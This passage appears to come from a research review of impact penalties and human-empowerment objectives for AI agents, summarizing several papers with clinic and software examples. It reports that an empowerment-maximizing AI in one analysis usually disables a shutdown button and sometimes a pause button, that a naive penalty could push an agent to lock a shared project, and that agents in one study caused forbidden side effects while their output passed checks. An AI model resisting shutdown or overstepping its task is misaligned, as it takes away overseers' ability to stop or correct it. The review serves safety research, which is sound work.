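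*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the theory further and now requires someone to supply the model of human behaviour. People in the model can react to the AI's past actions, but not to plans they can't observe. The AI's behaviour changes with the predicted rate of human mistakes. For example, the AI chooses how many times to ask for confirmation before carrying out a command. With the paper's formula and a human discount factor of 0.99, it doesn't ask if people make mistakes 1% of the time, asks once if they make them 10% of the time, and asks twice at 30%.

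The paper mentions that a designer could use the measure as a limit, by requiring that people's power never fall below its starting level. This would be close to an impact penalty with a starting state baseline, and it wouldn't need an idle world. The paper cautions that the requirement may be impossible to meet. Like any starting state baseline, it would also count losses that the AI didn't cause. Heitzig and Potham mostly study an AI that tries to increase people's power instead.

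Such an AI may resist shutdown. In their analysis, it usually disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It usually leaves a pause button working, unless people are too likely to press one of the buttons or would lose too much power during the pause. Suppose the clinic's nurse has 1 bit of power while the AI works, and a manager pauses the AI without telling the nurse. An attentive nurse loses 0.29 bits and a dependent one loses 0.94, so the AI has more reason to disable the pause button in a clinic that relies on it more.

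Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will start to act at random or against people's interests, which would give it a reason to reduce their dependence on it. The incentive may be weak. If the AI assumes a 1% chance that it will go silent, the dependent nurse has 0.99 bits of power, compared with 1 bit for the nurse who always notices.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) applies a related measure to bystanders. In its gridworlds, an assistant moves boxes to help one user while a bystander goes about their own business. The bystander's empowerment is the mutual information between their actions and the later state of the world, which is roughly how much knowing the actions helps predict that state. The harm is how much lower this empowerment is than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.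 This loss occurred in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions.

Yang and colleagues keep the user's and the bystander's policies fixed, and note that real people might adapt. Their version of empowerment also depends on what the bystander usually does. Suppose the bystander can turn left or right, and the assistant blocks the way so that both turns lead to the same place. A bystander who chooses each direction half the time loses 1 bit of empowerment. One who goes left 95% of the time loses only 0.29 bits, and one who always goes left loses nothing, although the assistant has removed the same option from all three. Heitzig and Potham avoid this dependence by averaging over goals that people might have.

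### Penalties for language-model agents

Language-model agents now edit files, send messages and place orders, so an impact penalty for them would constantly have to account for other people. There seems to be no published penalty for such agents that models how people would respond if the agent did nothing.

Overman and Bayati's method is the closest in form. It compares each proposed action with a cautious one. In their coding tests, the cautious action was a patch that the agent wrote with little effort, and in text adventures, it was the option with the fewest ethical violations. The method assumes that the cautious action never does harm. For an ordering AI that defers to a nurse, this means assuming that the nurse always handles the request. If the nurse doesn't notice it, patients go without medicine, but the method still treats deferring as harmless.

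Other work compares the state of a computer system before and after the agent's work. *Learning What to Change* (2026) trains agents that help with teaching and keep records of what each pupil has learned. Before this training, the agent's text passed the quality check in 169 of 180 trials, but the agent left the records in the right state in only 92, and 84 trials had a forbidden side effect. The new reward also checks that protected records haven't changed. This works like a starting-state baseline restricted to a list of records, and it doesn't require predicting what the teacher or pupil would do. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examines whether penalties, among other remedies, could stop agents from harming an absent team that shares their files, but the team in its model takes no actions.

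According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluations, or added guards that block risky actions while the agent runs. One guard blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Software tools can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". These methods need no baseline, but whether an action is reversible can depend on what other people have done. An agent can withdraw an email if nobody has opened it, and restore a deleted file if a colleague kept a copy.

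*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does represent society at large. It projects how a language model's advice could spread through social systems over time, to help make models safer. Its framework isn't a penalty and has no baseline. A designer could run the projection with and without the advice and penalize the difference, but the run without the advice would still be a forecast of what people would do if the AI gave none.

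Penalties that ignore people are easier to get right when nobody else acts while the agent works. In a real software project, colleagues change files at the same time. A penalty on every difference from the starting state would penalize the agent for their changes, giving it a reason to lock the project if it could, just as the robot had a reason to take the sushi.

Software has a partial remedy that clinics mostly lack. Version control systems record who made each change, so a designer can subtract colleagues' edits without forecasting them. This makes the replay assumption again by holding other people's recorded actions fixed, and it gives the right answer if the colleagues would have made the same edits without the agent. But if a colleague spends the afternoon repairing code that the agent's change broke, the subtraction leaves that repair out of the agent's measured impact. And if a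 colleague would have fixed the original bug by hand that evening, the log doesn't show it.
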